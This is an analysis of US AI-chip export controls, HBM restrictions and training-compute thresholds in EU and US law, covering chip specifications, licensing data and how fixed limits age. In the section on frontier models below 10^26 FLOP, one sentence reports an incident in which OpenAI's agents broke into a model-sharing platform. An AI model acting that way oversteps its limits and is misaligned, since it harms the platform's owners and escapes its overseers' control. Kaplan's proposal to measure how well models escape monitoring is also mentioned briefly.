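In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with 25% going to the US government. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out how the agency would review the license applications.

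Sellers still need a licence to export these chips. Before the rule, officials reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse. They now decide case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the seller meets a list of conditions. The presumption of denial still applies to chips that reach either limit, to exports from outside the US, and to Chinese companies' sites in most other countries.

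Total DRAM bandwidth covers both HBM in the chip's own package and graphics memory outside it. BIS excludes remote memory that a chip reaches over an interconnect, provided that its bandwidth counts as interconnect bandwidth instead. Sellers must report interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, and a laboratory must check them, but the rules limit neither. In principle, a designer could therefore move some memory behind a link and stay under the DRAM bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s.

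The conditions make that kind of redesign unattractive. According to the rule's summary, the chip must have been on sale in the US when BIS published the rule. The seller must also show that the total TPP it exports to China and Macau is at most half the total it has shipped to American customers for the same product. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

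The seller must also certify that:

- the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users
- the buyer is not a military user and will screen anyone who gets remote access to the chips
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the US.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. The condition on factory capacity refers to the plants that make processors and does not mention HBM, the scarcer part. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department about the H200 rule and HBM the day before the rule took effect, citing news reports about the memory shortage.

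### Where current chips fall

The rule names two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X is 0.4% below the TPP limit and 8% below the bandwidth limit, so BIS probably set both limits with that chip in mind.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 limit | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
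| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 8,000 | No |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 19,200 | No |

Blackwell and Rubin exceed both the TPP limit and the bandwidth limit, so the bandwidth limit changes nothing for them. It matters for chips that nobody has built yet, such as one with the H20's arithmetic speed and Rubin's memory. That chip would generate text several times faster than an H200, and its TPP of 2,400 would be far below the limit of 21,000, but the bandwidth limit would exclude it.

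A chip can pass the bandwidth test and still fail the limit on arithmetic performance, which is measured as TPP. A GB300 with only one of its two processor dies and half its memory would pass with a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second but fail with a TPP of 30,000. Nvidia was working on a chip like this for China in 2025, the B30A.

### What has changed since January 2026

#### Licences and deliveries

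The Commerce Department approved far more chips than reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that House records show licences for over 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked as approved but not shipped. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

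In July, Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia H200s had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

China also restricts the trade by approving imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that US licenses allow each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them must stay outside the mainland.

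If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, their combined memory bandwidth would be 4.2 million terabytes a second, about 6% of what Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips sold to date. The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received have about 0.1% of Epoch AI's total. The approved chips would contain as much HBM as 430,000 GB300s.

#### Rules on remote access

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that companies headquartered in China need licences for their sites abroad, a requirement since November 2023. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also required a licence to supply chips to data centres that sell large amounts of computing to such companies. It extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,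 Thailand and Brazil, though sales there to companies headquartered in the United States need no licence if the seller reports them.

The same rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

An aggregate TPP of 12 million triggers the data-centre rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. About 760 H200s, 200 GB300s or 86 Rubin GPUs reach that total. The H200s have a combined memory bandwidth of about 3,600 terabytes a second, more than twice that of either newer set, so a customer who mainly wants to generate text would get the most out of the allowance by renting older chips. The H20 may not count at all, because Nvidia designed it to fall outside the list entry the rule relies on.

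#### Congress

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill requiring licences for certain AI chips (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The bill, called the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review chip sales as it reviews arms sales. The draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). The committee's version would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win*, 2026). The bill was still before Congress in July, according to Forkast.

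### HBM as a limit on Chinese chips

Export controls on HBM aim to limit China's ability to make AI chips, in addition to the rules that limit which finished chips it can buy. Chip designers buy HBM separately and join it to the processor late in production, so a country can have working processors but too little HBM to finish its AI chips.

The controls took effect with a month's notice, after nine months of signals that they were coming. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung during those nine months and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the final month. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips if every chip works, or about 1.1 million at the 70% yield the article assumes for 2026.

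The article estimates that Chinese makers could produce about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 chips with the performance of an H100. These figures are consistent only if "dies" means finished stacks, since 7 million divided by 8 and multiplied by 0.7 is about 610,000. Seven million single layers would be enough for fewer than 100,000 chips. AI Frontiers calls the estimate highly uncertain.

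Later reports suggest it was too high. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was producing HBM2 early in the year. By August it was making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reports that only 20–30% of CXMT's output worked. At a 25% yield, each working stack takes 3.6 times as much silicon as it would at 90%. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

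*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was shipping HBM with its chips without naming the source. The stacks could come from a stockpile, small Chinese production lines or smuggling. Each possibility leads to a different forecast, because a stockpile runs out, for example, while a production line usually improves.

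#### Gaps in the controls

AI Frontiers describes several ways around the controls besides stockpiling. In late 2024 and early 2025, some Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that the combination counted as a finished chip but buyers in China could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis believes this trade has stopped, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal.

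The rules leave a larger gap in equipment. The December 2024 rule exempts companies based in Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments have their own controls. These companies can still sell older lithography machines to China, and CXMT can use them to make finer features by exposing each layer several times, though this is slower and causes more defects. The rule also doesn't cover equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins dies without the usual space between them and will probably be needed for taller memory stacks.

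CXMT is also not on the Entity List, which names companies that American firms can't sell to without a special licence. The article attributes this partly to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. One analysis it cites found that CXMT had enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

A separate rule would have extended the Entity List to subsidiaries that listed companies control. The government suspended it for a year in November 2025 during trade talks with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

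Licensed chips could bring in more memory bandwidth than Chinese factories make. An H200 has six HBM stacks, so 879,000 H200s would contain 5.3 million stacks, fewer than the 7 million that Chinese factories are estimated to make in 2026. But they would have about twice the total memory bandwidth of 600,000 chips like the H100. H200 shipments therefore weaken the effect of the HBM controls, though only slightly so far because few have arrived.

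### How quickly the limits age

BIS writes its limits as fixed numbers, while chips keep getting faster. From the H100 to Rubin, low-precision arithmetic speed grew about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 2.4-fold and NVLink bandwidth 1.8-fold. At these rates, a limit on arithmetic falls by half relative to the best chip every 15 months, a limit on memory bandwidth every 19 months and a limit on interconnect every 28 months.

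The next table shows the ratio of each limit to the specification of Nvidia's best data-centre GPU at the time, and the same ratio for Rubin. The last column shows the ratios if the same growth rates continue for four more years.

| Limit | When BIS set it | Rubin, 2026 | 2030, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, TPP of 4,800 | 30% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| October 2022, interconnect of 600 GB/s | 67% | 20% | 6% |
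| April 2025, memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s | 18% | 7% | 1.3% |
| January 2026, TPP of 21,000 | 35% | 15% | 1.7% |
| January 2026, DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | 81% | 34% | 6% |

Over the whole period, the January 2026 bandwidth limit falls behind the best chips more slowly than the arithmetic limit. In the latest generation, from the GB300 to Rubin, the two limits fell behind equally fast because arithmetic and bandwidth both grew about 2.3- to 2.4-fold. If bandwidth instead followed the older trend that Gholami and colleagues measured, growing 1.6-fold every two years, the limit would still be 13% of the best chip's bandwidth in 2030.

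A fixed limit gets stricter as chips improve, without any new decision. That helps if BIS wants to keep China behind the US, but it could be a fault if the limit has another purpose. Matching the memory bandwidth of one Rubin GPU takes four H200s, and matching its arithmetic takes nine. If the limit stayed fixed, the gap would be several times wider by 2030.

The limit on the number of chips also becomes outdated. China's allowance of H200s is half the total shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale. Once American customers stop buying H200s, the allowance stops growing.

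As they age, the thresholds can also cover products that BIS never meant to restrict. In 2022 a TPP of 4,800 was the level of a top data-centre chip, but a gaming card had already passed it. Memory limits have the same problem. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a memory bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes a second, and in 2025 the company released a Chinese version with 1,344, just below the April limit. The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 200 GB300s, which cost roughly $8 million at late-2025 prices, but by 2030 about ten GPUs could reach it.

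AI Frontiers argues that the US should base its limits on what China can make in large quantities, not on the best American chips. By that standard, a limit is out of date once Chinese factories reach it, however fast Nvidia's chips improve. The HBM limit may already be close to that point for older generations, since CXMT makes HBM2, which exceeds the limit of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. But China needs more HBM stacks as well as better ones, so selling it even HBM2 would probably let it finish more chips.

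Regulators can also set limits that change on a schedule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories to presume that an advanced processor from an unfamiliar designer is a restricted AI chip. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a factory can overcome the presumption if the finished chip contains no HBM and has fewer than 35 billion transistors in 2027, or 40 billion from 2029. For comparison, the H100 has 80 billion.

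That increase is 14% in two years, far slower than the growth in arithmetic or bandwidth. The schedule allows ordinary chips to become more complex but does not keep pace with AI chips. The rule also treats HBM as a sign that a chip is meant for AI, and this test will keep working as long as HBM is too expensive for other uses.

### Arguments over a memory limit

The H20 is the strongest evidence for counting memory, because a limit on total processing performance (TPP) allowed the export of a chip that matched the H100 at generating text. As reinforcement learning and AI agents take up more of the world's computing, a rule that ignores memory would not account for a growing share of what chips are used for.

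Limits on memory are also easier to enforce than limits on computing power. Three companies make 97% of HBM, according to AI Frontiers, and all are in South Korea or the US. A chip designer can lower a processor's TPP by disabling some of its circuits, but an HBM stack is a separate product with a known speed.

Bandwidth is a poor guide to performance on prefill and pretraining, though, because arithmetic speed is the main limit there. Nvidia's planned prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, would have had less than a third of the memory bandwidth that the January 2026 rule allows, so a rule that counted only bandwidth would allow its export. This is a good reason to keep limits on both arithmetic and bandwidth, as BIS has done.

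#### Chips without HBM

The definition of total DRAM bandwidth excludes memory built into the processor, because that memory is not DRAM. Groq's latest chip has no HBM and reads its on-chip memory at 23 times the January 2026 DRAM bandwidth limit. Only the tests on arithmetic apply to such a chip. Cerebras' wafer-sized chips also use on-chip memory, but they exceed any TPP limit many times over.

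Chinese designers could try the same approach to avoid the HBM controls, but they would need a great deal of silicon. Groq's chip stores about half a gigabyte, so holding a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes about 1,000 chips, while a single GB200 rack can hold many copies of them. China is also short of advanced processor manufacturing, so for now this gap in the definition is of little practical use.

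#### What the limit leaves out

Neither January 2026 limit covers memory capacity or interconnect. A chip with a terabyte of memory would pass if its memory bandwidth stayed under the limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it could store the histories of many more AI agents than an H200. The rule also doesn't limit how many chips can be linked together, although linking chips into larger groups produced much of the gain from the H100 to Blackwell. Both gaps are small because a chip must already be on sale to qualify, but they would matter if BIS used the same two limits in a rule without that condition.

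Software can also reduce how many bytes a chip reads per token, as DeepSeek did when it compressed the KV cache. A buyer limited to 4.8 terabytes a second can then get more text out of a chip each year. Software makes better use of arithmetic too, so these gains weaken any hardware limit and aren't a reason to prefer TPP.

#### The cost to exporters

A change in what BIS measures can make existing stock unsellable, as Nvidia's $5.5 billion warning showed. Each redesign also takes engineering time, and the next rule may ban the result. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the AI Diffusion Rule imposed controls on mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of how buyers used them. A low memory limit could also restrict consumer products, because graphics cards need fast memory too.

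The other drawback is that Chinese buyers turn to Chinese suppliers. AI Frontiers explains the decision to sell the H200 partly as an attempt to take customers from Huawei, on the theory that companies that can buy American chips won't want inferior ones. By that reasoning, strict HBM controls and looser chip sales support each other, because Huawei can't easily improve its chips without better memory. James reports that by August 2026 Chinese-made chips had taken over most of the Chinese market. If so, the H200's memory advantage matters less than whether buyers can get the chip.

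The 2026 shortage weakens the economic argument for exports. HBM makers can sell everything they produce, so an H200 sold to China uses memory that could have gone into a chip for someone else. The seller still earns money from the sale, but the industry doesn't sell more memory. Lost sales would be a stronger objection to a memory limit if HBM makers had stacks they couldn't sell.

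## What do component costs mean for training-compute thresholds?

Some laws apply to AI models trained with more than a fixed number of FLOP. As hardware gets cheaper, smaller developers can afford to pass this threshold, and memory and interconnect prices have a modest effect on how soon they do. Better algorithms change what the laws cover far more, because they let developers build strong models with fewer FLOP.

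### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. The Act allows the threshold to be changed but has no formula for changing it.

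California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train a model above this threshold is a "frontier developer", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. These large developers must publish a framework explaining their safety standards and how they assess risk.

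New York's law also uses the 10^26 threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In November 2026 California's governor announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards, which would make it matter more whether a model is above or below the threshold.

Both the EU and California count more than pretraining toward their compute thresholds. The EU includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Public estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo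 et al., 2025). A model can therefore exceed a legal threshold even if its published estimate is below it.

The first rule of this kind was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters with both a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second and networking above 100 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

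### What 10^26 FLOP costs

The calculation below uses the late-2025 price of Nvidia's GB200 and the same assumption as before of three years' use at 40% of peak speed.

- A GB200 performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so over its life it does about 9.5 × 10^22 useful operations.
- 10^26 operations therefore take the whole working life of about 1,060 GPUs. In practice a developer would use some 12,700 of them for three months.
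- Each GPU costs about $37,000, and its share of the network about $10,000. The hardware for the run therefore costs about $50 million.

Networking and HBM account for about $13 million of that sum, with HBM priced at its 2026 average of $13 per gigabyte. The other $37 million pays for the rest of the chip, including Nvidia's margin. The total excludes buildings, electricity, staff and failed experiments.

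One of the few public training-cost figures is consistent with this method. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On H100s at their 2025 price, 10^26 operations would have cost about $69 million in chips alone, so a $30 million run would have used about 4 × 10^25.

To project the cost forward, let t be the number of years after the end of 2025 and g the yearly growth in the memory and networking that a dollar buys. In millions of dollars,

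cost = 37 × 1.49^(−t) + 13 × (1 + g)^(−t)

The 1.49 comes from the trend Epoch AI fitted to chip sales. In the first row of the table, memory and networking improve just as fast. In the second row, they improve 20% a year, the recent rate for HBM bandwidth per dollar. In the third, the memory and networking needed for each FLOP never get cheaper. The last column shows when a developer with $20 million for hardware can afford the run.

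| Memory and networking per dollar | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | $20 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 49% a year | $50 million | $34 million | $15 million | $7 million | April 2028 |
| Grow 20% a year | $50 million | $36 million | $19 million | $10 million | October 2028 |
| Do not grow | $50 million | $38 million | $24 million | $18 million | March 2030 |

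In the last row, memory and networking rise from 26% of the cost to 72% by 2030. That case is extreme, because arithmetic speed limits pretraining more than memory bandwidth does. The six-month gap between the first two rows is more realistic. It is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch's trend, which has a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year. The developer reaches the threshold in December 2028 if everything improves at 36% a year, and in October 2027 if everything improves at 66%.

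Budget growth shrinks the gap further. A developer that could spend $10 million at the end of 2025 and raises this by 50% a year reaches 10^26 at the end of 2027 in the first case, in March 2028 in the second and in June 2028 in the third.

Market prices could push the dates back for a while. If HBM reaches the roughly $30 per gigabyte that TrendForce's forecast for 2027 implies, the GB200 run would cost about $3.5 million more, a 7% increase. Much of that increase would be suppliers' margin, which could disappear when the shortage ends.

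Number format matters more than any of this. Unlike TPP, the training thresholds count every operation equally, regardless of number length. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov notes that Rubin performs 4.4 times as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, compared with twice as many on older chips. A developer could therefore pass 10^26 operations by switching to 8-bit training on Rubin, without more hardware, a larger budget or a better model.

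In California, cheaper hardware mostly brings more developers under the lighter tier of duties, because the revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier ones. The EU's presumption has no revenue test. Its threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which cost about $3.4 million in hardware at the end of 2026 (first row of the table), an amount many companies can already afford. Mistral trained Large 4 with an estimated 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

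### Frontier models below 10^26

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used considerably fewer. His colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the count includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

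California's threshold therefore doesn't cover most of the year's models from one of the leading companies. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, since Nesov thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. But SB 53 requires a public transparency report only for new frontier models, so Claude models below the threshold don't need one. A company that kept every training run under 10^26 would be outside the law altogether, however capable its models were.

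IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's similar conclusion that a 10^26 FLOP trigger alone can miss capable models. He also said that because regulation relied on this trigger, it did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

Open-weight models use even less training compute. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is slightly below the EU's threshold, but it excludes later stages of training. The same calculation gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2. Both models have at least a trillion parameters, but only the active ones count toward these totals.

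Part of this comes from better algorithms. If they improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. Combined with Epoch's estimate that hardware improves 1.49-fold a year, this means the hardware cost of a given ability falls about ninefold a year. If hardware improved only 20% a year, the cost would still fall about sevenfold, so component costs have little influence on how soon small developers can build what today's leaders have.

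As hardware gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold, including some whose models are far from the frontier. Better algorithms also let developers train strong models with less compute, so those models can stay below the threshold. No single change to the threshold would fix both problems, because the first requires raising it and the second requires lowering it.

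The low figures are a bigger problem for some proposals than for SB 53. backslashN pointed to Plan A, a proposed international regime that would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If 10^26 FLOP or less is enough for a dangerous model, there are many more clusters to monitor. Nesov was less alarmed. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that this year's new training methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Matching it would then still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor would take more.

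### What a training count leaves out

A model's effect on the world depends partly on how many copies of it run, but a training-compute threshold applies in the same way whether the model runs on one rack or a thousand, and it doesn't change when capacity grows after release. At about 2,600 long agent sessions per GB200 rack, a thousand racks could hold the caches of 2.6 million sessions. Pistillo and colleagues note that the total compute spent running a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

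Both laws' definitions include reinforcement learning, but its FLOP count understates the hardware it uses, because generating text uses so little of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. The 12,700 GPUs that perform 10^26 operations in three months of pretraining at 40% of peak would perform only 2.5 × 10^25 in three months of generating attempts at problems at 10% of peak. A developer could therefore use four times as much GPU time for this training as for pretraining before reaching the threshold.

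That matters because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without further pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models had nearly identical pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons within one company are more reliable.

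The total also depends on whether regulators count the computation used to generate text during training. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, model updates accounted for only a fifth of the computation.

The 2023 order's cluster definition had a different gap, because its computing limit applied to each site separately. The limit of 10^20 operations a second equals about 50,500 H100s or 5,700 Rubin GPUs, counted in 8-bit operations. At 40% of peak, a cluster of that size reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days. The networking test did little to narrow the definition, since each H100 in a typical AI cluster already had a 400-gigabit connection. A developer could have split the chips among eight sites, each far below the limit, and synchronised them rarely over slow links. If Epoch's estimate of the lost efficiency holds at that scale, the run would have taken about 43 days instead of 29.

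A cluster could also stay under the limit by using chips with slow arithmetic. A cluster of 300,000 H20s has a peak of 8.9 × 10^19 operations a second, just under the limit, but seven times the memory bandwidth of the 50,500 H100s. It would have been one of the world's largest sites for running AI models, and the order would not have required anyone to report it.

### Changing the number

Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Anthropic, by contrast, wants a lower threshold in American rules. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it can't see their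 data.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller developers and favour better-funded ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the cutoff. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, at least for Anthropic, since some of its frontier models used less than ten times the cutoff. Sacks's concern about cost is reasonable, because a training run costing a few million dollars would cross the cutoff. But a revenue test like California's would exempt most companies that spend so little, so the dispute is mainly about whether to combine a compute cutoff with a revenue test.

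Revenue is a crude proxy for capability. A well-funded start-up can train a strong model before it sells much, and a large company can exceed a revenue threshold with only a weak model. Revenue works better as a second condition that spares small firms the compliance costs than as a measure of risk.

Scheduled reviews are another remedy. California's technology department must review the definitions in the state's AI law every year and recommend changes, considering the thresholds in international standards and federal law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value will depend on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. Algorithms are improving sixfold a year, so even a yearly review could come too late.

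### Measuring something else

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the laws are about. Kaplan proposes combining tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can escape monitoring and how much of the work of developing new systems AI already does. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe.

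However, nobody can test a model before it exists, and abilities can appear suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored near zero on simple sums until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. They therefore recommend using a compute threshold to identify which models need closer scrutiny, such as testing, and having a way to update the threshold.

Other proposals cover a company's total compute instead of single models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they divide their compute among serving customers, safety work and research on more capable models, with an independent auditor checking the figures. They would then cap the last category, and roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. Anthropic's *Measurements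 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes compute allocation as one of three measures. Such disclosures would cover serving and reinforcement learning, which a per-model count handles badly. However, they are usually expressed in H100-equivalents, a unit that greatly underrates chips like the H20 for generating text.

Total memory bandwidth would be a better unit for the serving part. For example, a reporting duty could start at 1% of Epoch's estimate of the total bandwidth of all AI chips sold, or 700,000 terabytes a second. That is about 87,500 GB300s or 175,000 H20s. A company can calculate its total from its purchase records and the specifications for single chips, which BIS already uses. The measure would work poorly for chips that store models in on-chip memory. It also can't show which model the hardware is running, so it suits a duty on operators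 of large fleets but can't replace a trigger for a particular model.

### Why regulators keep FLOP

Pistillo and colleagues favor FLOP for practical advantages that the alternatives lack. Every large model needs training compute, and the count is objective. Developers can estimate it before they start, because they have to reserve the chips, so a regulatory duty can begin before the model is built. Serving capacity, by contrast, becomes known only at release and changes from week to week. The cost of a large run also keeps most universities and small companies below the threshold, though this advantage shrinks as hardware gets cheaper.

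Training compute is also hard to hide, since a large run needs a data centre and a lot of steady power. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy. Researchers got that result on cooperative systems, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads the work among several cloud providers. No jurisdiction yet has an independent technical way to check the compute figures companies report.

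Regulators could eventually check memory and interconnect use as well. The H100 already has internal counters for operations, memory accesses and NVLink traffic, so a regulator could in principle collect all three counts. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner can interfere with them through the chip's firmware. Tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, by one estimate that Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread.
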